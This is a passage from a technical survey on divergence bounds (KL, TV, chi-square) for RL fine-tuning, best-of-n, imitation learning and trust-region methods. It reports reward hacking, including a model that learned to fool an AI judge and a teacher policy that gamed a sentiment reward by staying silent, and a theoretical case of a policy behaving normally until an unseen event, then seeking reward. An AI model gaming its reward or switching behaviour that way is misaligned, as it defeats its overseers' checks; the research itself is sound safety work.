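TV is the total probability that best-of-n removes from the ranks it makes less likely. These are the ranks below u* = n^(−1/(n−1)), where the ratio equals 1. The reference produces a response in these ranks with probability u* and best-of-n with probability (u*)ⁿ, so TV = u* − (u*)ⁿ. For n = 4, u* is 0.630 and (u*)⁴ is 0.157, so TV is 0.47.

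| n | KL | Pinsker's limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | True TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.26 (vacuous) | 0.98 | 0.92 |

For best-of-n, Pinsker's limit on total variation (TV) is vacuous from n = 20 onwards. A sharper inequality would not help much, because the true TV is also large. Suppose the selection ignores a second score, which is 100 for responses it ranks below the 63rd percentile of the reference's responses and 0 for the rest. The reference averages 63 on this score and best-of-4 averages 16, a loss of 47 points, which is the most the true TV allows. The cap of n on the probability ratio is more useful for rare harms. If 1 per cent of the reference's responses are harmful, at most 4 per cent of best-of-4's are.

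Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a language model has finitely many responses and can produce the same one twice. With two equally likely responses, for example, KL cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small when every response is improbable. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.0005 for n = 16 and δ = one in a million.

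The order of the arguments matters a great deal here. With the reference policy first, the formula in Mroueh's table of divergences is n − 1 − ln n. For n = 16, this gives 12.2 instead of 1.84 for the same pair of policies.

### KL in recent training runs

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, report KL for six training runs, all with β = 0.05. They trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The tasks were following instructions, general-knowledge questions and arithmetic puzzles. They estimated KL from 100 examples of each run's task, with the reference as the first argument. KL in this direction also gives a loss bound. The last column shows how far average accuracy fell on other tasks.

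| Run | KL, reference first | Pinsker's limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit | Guaranteed maximum loss, out of 100 | Measured drop on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, knowledge | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 87 | 0.6 |
| Llama, instructions | 2.6 | vacuous | 0.96 | 96 | 1.6 |
| Llama, knowledge | 4.1 | vacuous | 0.99 | 99 | 0.3 |
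| Qwen, arithmetic | 34.9 | vacuous | 1.00 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 70.6 | vacuous | 1.00 | 100 | −0.6 |

Runs with the same β had KL values that differed by a factor of more than 170. For four of the six runs, Pinsker's inequality gives no limit below the trivial one of 100 points. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always gives a lower limit, but for the arithmetic runs it is lower by less than a trillionth of a point. Limiting the loss to 10 points would require a KL of 0.02, and the smallest KL in these runs is 20 times that.

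The direction of the KL divergence matters again for rare failures. If the reference policy fails on 1 per cent of prompts, a limit of 0.4 on KL(reference ‖ learned) allows the learned policy to fail on up to 36 per cent, while the same limit on KL(learned ‖ reference) allows up to 19 per cent.

The models lost very little in practice, but the guarantee cannot explain this, because it covers only the prompts on which KL was measured and the last column concerns other tasks. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that KL on the new task, with the reference first, predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent among language models. Chen and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.52. One of their Qwen models, trained by supervised learning on its own correct answers,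 lost 14 points on other tasks at a KL of only 3.0, while the Llama run at 70.6 lost nothing. KL is a rough guide to forgetting, and two runs with similar values can forget very different amounts.

### Training without the penalty

Some developers omit the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and Kimi as a recipe that keeps the penalty for stability. The penalty slows training, and a program that checks the final answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

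Their own experiments show that the results depend heavily on the reward. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics problems for two sizes of Qwen 2.5, after training with either a rule-based checker or another language model as judge. The last column replaces the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises steep gradients in the objective and does not use the original model.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
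|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge and became far worse than when it started. The KL penalty prevented this, but gradient regularisation did even better. With the rule-based checker, the KL penalty did not help and limited the smaller model's improvement.

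A policy can stay fairly close to the reference without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning without one and found much smaller shifts than under supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to reinforcement learning adjusting the probabilities of responses that the model already produces. *Sparse but Critical* reports that a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL term, had almost the same next-token distribution as its base model at more than 83 per cent of positions. But replacing a small fraction of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices erased its accuracy gains, so a harmful change could also depend on a small fraction of tokens.

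A reward that depends only on the final answer does not constrain the wording of the reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that training on such a reward permits unlimited KL from human language, and that any cap on this KL lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They conclude that legible reasoning and top performance conflict. However, the theorem depends largely on putting the human distribution first in the KL. A model that is always right gives wrong answers zero probability, which makes this KL infinite even if its reasoning is easy to read. With the learned policy first, a model that keeps only the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions, has a KL of 0.69 nats if the reference is right half the time, and the style of those responses is unchanged. Sullivan and Koller say that their theorems do not establish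 how much drift practical training requires.

### True reward as KL grows

Because the guarantees are weak at these levels of KL, most of what researchers know about outcomes there comes from experiments. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data for training proxy reward models. As policies moved away from the initial model to maximise the proxy score, the gold score rose and then fell. At a given KL, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

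For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve for the change in gold score is d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of KL and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). The gold score should therefore fall back to the reference's level when KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, and fall below it at larger KL.

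*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. The paper used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold standard.

Gao and colleagues had no clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which excludes the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues studied. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

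$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the sub-Gaussian bound. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. A KL budget much above ln(pM) therefore cannot raise the ceiling, and it leaves more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

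They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192, at which the KL formula gives 8.0, and recorded the highest gold score. That peak grew roughly with the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fitted almost equally well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation against 99.2 per cent for the square root. Under either form, the peak rises slowly as comparisons are added. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 500 times as many would raise the theoretical ceiling by only 37 per cent.

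### When the reference is an imitation

So far the reference has been a policy that people trust. In language-model fine-tuning, it is usually a learned imitation of the people who wrote the training text, and staying close to an imitation guarantees less than staying close to the original. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A trusted policy never takes a certain action, and its imitation takes it 1 per cent of the time. The KL from the trusted policy to the imitation is only 0.01. A learned policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero KL from the imitation but infinite KL from the trusted policy. This can happen because KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so a small KL at each of two steps does not guarantee a small KL overall.

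Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable model of the demonstrator, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and then reweights them by how well they predicted the recorded behaviour. Any of these programs can be modified to behave as before until some event that has never yet happened, and to pursue maximum reward from then on. The modified program fits the past equally well, so the recorded data cannot lower its weight relative to the original. If the change adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator gives the modified behaviour at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. A policy that switches to seeking reward at the same event then has a KL of at most Δ bits from the imitator. For a change of 100 bits, that is at most 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime, however safe the demonstrator was.

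More training data helps very little, because it can only make the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument becomes a safety concern if we also assume that near-maximal reward requires unacceptable behaviour and that the agent is capable enough to find it.

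Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without chat training, play a student in a conversation. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of it to play the teacher, with a higher reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The original Mixtral was also the reference policy. A constant penalty per token had failed because it had no effect once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, and a stronger penalty stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built a hard KL limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the teacher's policy.

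With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also fell silent, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The first few silences accounted for most of the KL. After them, the reference model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 judged the conversations and preferred the original model's to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average KL per token was lower.

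The experiment supports part of the theory. A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to do in every conversation something that the reference does in only one of 22,000, so even a perfectly trustworthy reference would have given little protection. The claim that imitation made matters worse depends on a guess by Cohen and colleagues that real teachers fall silent in this way in fewer than one of 22,000 conversations. They also acknowledge that the theorem's imitator is unrealistic. The theory supposes that an agent's strategy is simple because it is optimal, and they acknowledge that this was not true of their agent.

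The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

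In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what its demonstrators could not. Another doubted that imitation is more limited than reward, since a situation familiar enough to extrapolate rewards is probably familiar enough to extrapolate normal behaviour. Someone replied that people can recognise a cured disease or a won game of chess even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. The first objection concerns usefulness and, like the other two comments, does not dispute the theorem. Cohen and colleagues largely concede it, saying that KL regularisation against inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman performance.

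### A flawed reference

Even a tight bound limits only how far the learned policy's outcomes can differ from the reference's. If 20 per cent of the reference's responses are harmful and TV is 0.05, between 15 and 25 per cent of the learned policy's responses are harmful. If TV is zero, the outcome loss is zero, but exactly 20 per cent of the learned policy's responses are still harmful, which may be unacceptable.

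A KL limit tight enough to prevent a large increase in harmful responses can also prevent developers from greatly reducing the reference policy's existing rate. With a limit of 0.02, no policy can reduce that rate from 20 per cent to below about 12.4 per cent. Eliminating harmful responses requires a KL of at least −ln 0.8, or about 0.22.

The reference policy also affects how well training can use people's preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues compare the trained policy's average utility with the best achievable when users disagree. If the preference data come from the reference policy, training with clipped rewards achieves a guarantee within a constant factor of the best possible. If the data come from a different distribution, the guarantee worsens in proportion to the largest log ratio between that distribution and the reference policy,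 in the regime they treat as representative.

A reference model that answers ordinary questions well may give dangerous answers to unusual ones, and limiting the average KL divergence over training prompts does not limit divergence on other prompts. To turn a loss bound into a limit on absolute harm, developers need to measure both the divergence and the reference's own rate of harm on the kinds of prompts the model will receive in use.

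## How per-step differences add up over a horizon

Many divergence limits apply to single decisions, such as one motor command or one token, but small differences can add up over a long episode. Two standard arguments extend a per-step limit to whole episodes, one using TV and the other KL. They can give very different bounds for the same pair of policies.

### From one step to T steps

Suppose that the TV between the two policies' action probabilities is at most ε in every state. TV is the smallest possible probability that two correlated draws differ. We can therefore run the policies side by side and correlate their choices so that, in any shared state, they pick different actions with probability at most ε. As long as they agree, they stay in the same state, because both runs can share the environment's random events. The probability that they agree at all T steps is at least (1−ε)^T,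 so

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{episodes})\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\le T\varepsilon.$$

This is a coupling argument. In the two-hour thermostat example, ε is 0.2, so the two limits on TV are 0.36 and 0.40. The true TV is 0.32.

It is enough to limit the average TV over the states that the reference visits, rather than the TV in every state. The probability that the policies first disagree at a given step is at most the average TV over the states that the reference visits at that step. The TV over episodes is therefore at most T times the average TV over all the reference's visits. The learned policy's choices in states that the reference never reaches don't affect this bound. Before the learned thermostat can let the room fall to 50°F, it must choose differently from the reference in some state that the reference does visit, and the average already includes that choice. Developers can estimate the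 average from the reference's episodes, without running the learned policy.

The other argument uses the chain rule for KL, by which the KL over episodes is the expected sum of the per-step KLs along episodes from the first policy. The rule holds because an episode's ratio is the product of the ratios for its actions, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the KL is at most δ in every state, the KL over episodes is at most Tδ, and Pinsker's inequality gives

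$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{episodes})\le\sqrt{T\delta/2}.$$

Suppose an episode consists of 100 coin flips. The reference's coin is fair, and the learned policy's coin lands heads with probability 0.51. The TV per flip is 0.01, so the bound Tε on the TV over the whole episode is 1, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. The tighter bound, 1 − 0.99^100, is 0.63. The KL per flip is about 0.0002, which adds up to 0.02 over 100 flips and limits the episode's TV to 0.1. The episode's true TV is about 0.08.

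Coupling gives a loose limit here because it counts two episodes as completely different if even one flip differs. A sequence with 51 heads is almost equally likely from either coin, and it takes thousands of flips to tell the coins apart. When every ratio is close to 1, the KL at each step is roughly proportional to the square of the TV. The limit from KL depends on the square root of the KL summed over all steps, so it grows with √T, while the limit from coupling grows with T.

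Coupling gives a tighter bound than KL when the learned policy sometimes takes an action that the reference never takes. If it does so with probability 0.001 at each step, KL(learned ‖ reference) is infinite. KL(reference ‖ learned) is about 0.001 per step, or 0.1 over 100 steps, so Pinsker's inequality limits the TV to 0.22. Coupling limits it to 0.095, which is the exact TV.

### A slip with no way back

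Suppose the reference policy receives a reward of 1 at every step. The learned policy does the same, except that at each step it has a 0.001 probability of entering a state it can never leave. It receives no reward on the step when it enters that state or on any later step.

| Steps, T | Expected loss | Share of the reference's return | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.5% | |
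| 100 | 4.9 | 4.9% | 89-fold |
| 1,000 | 368 | 36.8% | 75-fold |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 90.0% | 24-fold |

While slips are rare, the loss is close to εT²/2, so an episode ten times as long loses nearly a hundred times as much. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to slip, and the other from the reward that remains to be lost, since a slip halfway through the episode loses the remaining T/2. The growth slows once most episodes contain a slip, because the loss cannot exceed T.

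If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no policy with a per-step TV of at most ε = 0.001 can lose more than the table shows. The reward at step t depends only on what has happened by then, and a coupling argument shows that the probability that the two policies have differed by step t is at most 1 − (1−ε)^t. Adding these limits over all T steps gives exactly the losses in the table, so the quadratic growth is not the result of a loose proof.

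The units of reward matter when comparing bounds. If each step pays 1/T, so that a perfect episode is worth 1 whatever its length, the loss equals the share in the third column. It then rises from 0.049 at 100 steps to 0.368 at 1,000, which is less than eightfold. In general, the range of returns times TV gives these bounds:

| Known limit per step | Total reward between 0 and 1 | Up to 1 unit of reward per step |
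|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ ε | Tε | T²ε |
| KL ≤ δ | √(Tδ/2) | T√(Tδ/2) |

The middle column applies to a language model that earns one score for a whole answer, and the last column applies to a robot that earns reward for every second it stays upright. A bound that is linear in T and another that is quadratic in T may be equivalent for the same policy.

### Discounted rewards

With discounting, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) takes the place of T. Let α be the largest TV in any state, and suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Imagine that an episode stops in each state with probability 1−γ. The state where it stops is a draw from the discounted visitation distribution. On average, γ/(1−γ) actions come before that state, and each gives the two policies a chance of at most α to separate. The visitation distributions therefore satisfy

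$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{visited states})\le\frac{\gamma\,\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

Achiam and colleagues rely on a version of this inequality that replaces α with the average TV over the old policy's state visits. The same shift in visits causes a surrogate's error, which is second order in the policy change.

The action in the final state is one more chance to differ, so the TV between visits to state–action pairs is at most γα/(1−γ) + α, which equals α/(1−γ). The discounted return is the effective horizon times the average reward over those visits. Multiplying gives

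$$J(\text{reference})-J(\text{learned})\le\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For the slipping policy with γ = 0.99, the reference's return is 100, the bound on the loss is 10 and the actual loss is 9.1. With γ = 0.999, the reference's return is 1,000 and the actual loss is about 500, but the bound is vacuous because it equals the reference's entire return. Some researchers multiply returns by 1−γ so that they lie between 0 and 1. This removes one of the bound's two factors of 1/(1−γ), just as a reward of 1/T per step removes a factor of T.

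With the discount factors used in practice, the bound guarantees a small loss only if α is very small. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, as Dai and Gluzman (2021) note in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*. The largest possible return is then 200, and the bound is 40,000α. For the bound to limit the loss to a tenth of the largest return, α must be at most 0.0005.

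### Long-run average reward

Some systems run indefinitely, and their operators care about the average reward per step. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) proves that the discounted improvement bounds of Schulman and colleagues and of Achiam and colleagues fail in this setting as γ approaches 1. After multiplication by 1−γ, the guaranteed change in reward falls to minus infinity, although the true change in average reward stays finite. This happens because the factor 1/(1−γ) allows for a system that never recovers from a departure. Many systems do recover, and the bound should then depend on how long recovery takes.

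Zhang and Ross measure this with Kemeny's constant, κ. Pick a goal state at random, giving each state a probability equal to its long-run share of time. Kemeny's constant is the expected number of steps to reach the goal, or to return to it if the system starts there. It is the same for every starting state. Their result covers systems with finitely many states in which any policy eventually visits every state and does not cycle through them in a fixed rhythm:

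$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{long-run visits})\le(\kappa-1)\times(\text{average TV over the reference's visits}).$$

The published result uses the largest κ of any policy, but its proof needs only the learned policy's κ. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, adding the difference in the current action, as before, shows that the loss in average reward is at most κ times the average TV. So κ replaces the factor 1/(1−γ).

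For example, a machine might earn 1 per step while it works and 0 while it is stalled. At each working step, the reference policy has a 0.001 probability of taking an action that stalls it, and the learned policy has a 0.002 probability. If restarting takes 10 steps on average, the machine is stalled 0.99 per cent of the time under the reference policy and 1.96 per cent under the learned policy, so the learned policy's average reward is 0.0097 lower. If restarting takes 1,000 steps on average, the shares are 50 and 67 per cent, and the average reward is 0.167 lower. The values of κ−1 for the learned policy are 9.8 and 333 respectively, and the inequality gives the exact change in both cases.

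Kemeny's constant grows with the number of states even when the current state has no influence on the next, which is a drawback in large systems. For example, if every step leads to one of 1,000 states at random, κ is 1,000. Dai and Gluzman instead use an ergodicity coefficient, which equals 1 in this case. It measures how much the current state can change the expected time the system spends in each state. They show that no smaller constant would make this kind of inequality hold for every pair of systems. A single formula also covers both discounted and average rewards, and it stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

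The coefficient is hard to calculate for a large system, but Dai and Gluzman bound it under a simple condition. Suppose that, ten or more steps after leaving any state, the system is at least half as likely to be in each state as it is at the start of an episode. Then the coefficient is at most about 40 at γ = 0.999, where the effective horizon is 1,000. Checking the condition still requires knowing how the system behaves under the learned policy. Zhang and Ross also call their own factor impractical to calculate in high-dimensional problems.

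### Chi-square and ratio caps multiply

Averages of logarithms add up over an episode, but averages of squared ratios multiply. The quantity 1 + χ² is the average squared ratio under the reference. If χ² is the largest chi-square divergence in any state and C is a cap that holds in every state, then

$$1+\chi^2(\text{episodes})\le(1+\chi^2)^T,\qquad C(\text{episodes})\le C^T.$$

Both hold with equality if the two policies' ratios are the same in every state, as in the thermostat example. The coin example shows how differently the measures grow as episodes get longer.

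| Flips | KL | Pinsker's limit on TV | True TV | Chi-square | Smallest ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 400 million |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.68 | 54 | 10⁸⁶ |

Chi-square over the whole episode stays modest until T is comparable to 1/χ², where χ² is the per-flip value, and then grows rapidly. Here that happens at around 2,500 flips. The ratio cap grows large much sooner because it depends on the single most favoured episode, which is all heads. Neither coin would produce 10,000 heads in a row in practice, but a harmful outcome could depend on such a sequence, as in the earlier trading example.

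This growth makes it very hard to use either measure for losses with no known maximum. To keep the cap for a 1,000-step episode at 10, the per-step cap must be about 1.0023. Kosoy's method limits the ratio of visits instead, which avoids multiplying the per-step caps, but this works only if the total harm is a sum of separate harms.

### The quadratic bound in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations by an expert, such as a human driver. The expert is the reference policy. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Researchers in the field therefore have long experience with policies that are close to a reference at each step in the states the reference visits.

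Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In their version, if the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, ε is the average TV, so this is the coupling bound, Tε, times the range of returns, T.

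*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same reasoning as the slip example to explain why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers can lose all T − t + 1 remaining units.

An example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues quote, shows that errors can compound even when mistakes are not permanent. A learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. Its error rate is ε when it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The formula for its expected number of mistakes matches a process in which one error makes all later predictions wrong until another error corrects them. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average when it receives the correct previous items, and about 4.7 when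 it relies on its own predictions.

The extra cost grows more slowly if the expert could recover quickly from a mistake. Ross and colleagues let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. They replace the expert's actions with the learner's one step at a time and add up the extra costs, which gives a bound of uTε. For 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001 and u = 10, the extra cost is at most 10, whereas the slipping policy lost 368. They also show that u stays bounded as T grows if the system under the expert mixes rapidly, meaning that its starting state soon has little effect on its later states. Rapid mixing also keeps the constants for average reward small.

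In this bound, ε is the error rate in the states the learner visits, and a low error rate in the states the expert visits does not ensure that ε is low. A driver who never leaves the lane provides no examples of how to return to it. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This removes a factor of T when mistakes are recoverable, but u can be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, even methods that can question the expert do no better than behaviour cloning.

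### When the horizon stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. In practice, ε depends on the training, and longer demonstrations contain more information. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that this extra information can eliminate the dependence on the horizon. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result in terms of the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of Σ(√P − √Q)² and is never smaller than TV.

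Suppose the learner chooses among N policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks the one that gives the n demonstrations the highest probability. With probability at least 95 per cent, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's episodes and the expert's is at most 2 ln(N/0.05)/n. If the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the unsquared distance. With a million policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss is at most 0.058, regardless of the number of steps in an episode.

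The standard training objective, behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, adds up the negative log probabilities of the expert's actions. Language models learn next-token prediction with the same loss. Over a whole demonstration, the sum is the negative log probability of the entire sequence of actions, so minimising it compares policies over whole episodes. The policy that slips with probability 0.001 at each step gives a flawless demonstration of 1,000 steps a probability of 0.37, and one of 10,000 steps a probability of 0.00005. A policy that never slips gives both a probability of 1. The loss therefore penalises a given rate of slipping more heavily when the demonstrations are longer.

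This is consistent with the slip example, where the slip rate stays fixed as T grows, because here training with enough demonstrations makes the per-step error small enough for the horizon. The number of policies, N, must also not grow too quickly with T. If a learner chooses separately among ten options at each step, N = 10^T, and ln N puts a factor of T back into the bound. Rohatgi and colleagues note that sharing parameters across steps avoids this. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, the bound on the total loss still grows in proportion to T, because the total reward does.

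### Experts that the learner cannot copy exactly

The result also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A small language model cannot reproduce every pattern in internet text, and a robot with one camera cannot copy an expert who saw the whole room. Statisticians call such a learner misspecified, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction can amplify its errors. If the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, training can choose one whose squared distance is on the order of Tε², up to a constant maximum. With ε² = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the best model loses at most 1 point out of 100, while the guarantee for the chosen model may only limit its loss to around 30 points.

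The data contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator whose squared distance stays within a constant factor of the best possible, but it requires a min–max optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also prove that any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, including those of methods such as DAgger, has a factor at least proportional to T in the worst case. For a simplified class of language models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that every efficient algorithm has a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of ln T. With only two possible tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can divide the factor of T by any chosen constant.

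Next-token prediction avoids the amplification if the best model is close to the expert in chi-square divergence over whole sequences. That condition is much stronger, because a small chi-square divergence per token can become very large over a long text.

Experiments fit this account. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies how to train a policy with a limited view of its environment to copy an expert. Behaviour cloning's loss grew strongly with the horizon, even after it was divided by the horizon and by the rate of wrong predictions. DAgger's loss grew less, probably because its mistakes were recoverable. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, in which the learner could represent the expert, had shown little dependence on the horizon. The paper concludes that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data.

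### Continuous actions

TV is a poor measure of closeness for a policy that sets a steering angle. If two policies always choose angles that differ by a thousandth of a degree, the KL between them is infinite and the TV is 1, so the coupling bound is vacuous after a single step. A useful bound needs the size of the difference between actions and some knowledge of how the system responds to it.

Small errors can then compound much faster than T². An error that grows by 5 per cent at each step is 131 times as large after 100 steps and about 17,000 times as large after 200. This can happen in unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on end. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that it can also happen in systems where the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with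 no control. For some families of such problems, any learner restricted to smooth, deterministic policies has an error in use that is exponentially larger in T than the best achievable error on the expert's data, and adding noise that does not depend on the state does not help.

The proof constructs two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to determine which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not imitate either expert. A smooth policy that matches the demonstrations well must therefore destabilise one of the systems.

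In a simulation, an ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error drifted further and further from the expert's path. Diffusion policies, which can represent several distinct actions in the same state, did better, especially when they committed to four or eight actions at a time, a technique called action chunking. Yet random actions, or none at all, eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable and the errors they caused did not accumulate. The simulation was designed to be difficult, so it does not show how often real robots have this problem.

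*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that chunking also reduces the number of decisions at which errors can compound. A robot that executes eight actions per decision makes 125 decisions in 1,000 steps. But it cannot react to anything unexpected during a chunk.

Better data can also limit how much errors compound. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that compounding is limited under plain behaviour cloning if the expert's controls keep the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system may be unstable and the data lack this spread, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that some dependence on the horizon may remain in general, because demonstrations cannot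 confirm that a learner matches the expert far from the paths the expert took. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore advises developers to check which states their data cover before they blame supervised learning for a failed imitation.

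## Trust-region guarantees of improvement

The bounds in earlier sections treat every departure from the reference policy as a possible loss. Trust-region methods use episodes from the current policy to estimate which departures help, and limit each update to policies close enough to the current one for the estimate to be reliable. Training consists of many such updates, so the reference in each guarantee is the policy just before the update, which may not be one that people trust.

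### The gain as a sum of advantages

Let V(s) be the old policy's expected return from state s onwards. The advantage A(s, a) is how much better it is to take action a in state s, and then follow the old policy, than to follow the old policy throughout:

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V(s')\big]-V(s),$$

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. In every state, the advantages average zero when weighted by the old policy's own action probabilities.

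Suppose we run the new policy for one episode and add up the discounted terms that make up these advantages:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t-V(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes. Each step adds the discounted value of the next state, and the following step subtracts it again, so only −V(s₀) remains beside the rewards. Averaging over the new policy's episodes turns the left-hand side into the expected sum of advantages. On the right, the rewards average J(new), and V(s₀) averages J(old) because both policies start from the same distribution of states. Therefore

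$$J(\text{new})-J(\text{old})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{new}},\,a\sim \text{new}}\big[A(s,a)\big],$$

where d_new is the new policy's discounted visitation distribution. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this identity, which later papers call the performance-difference lemma. It is exact, even for policies that have nothing in common.

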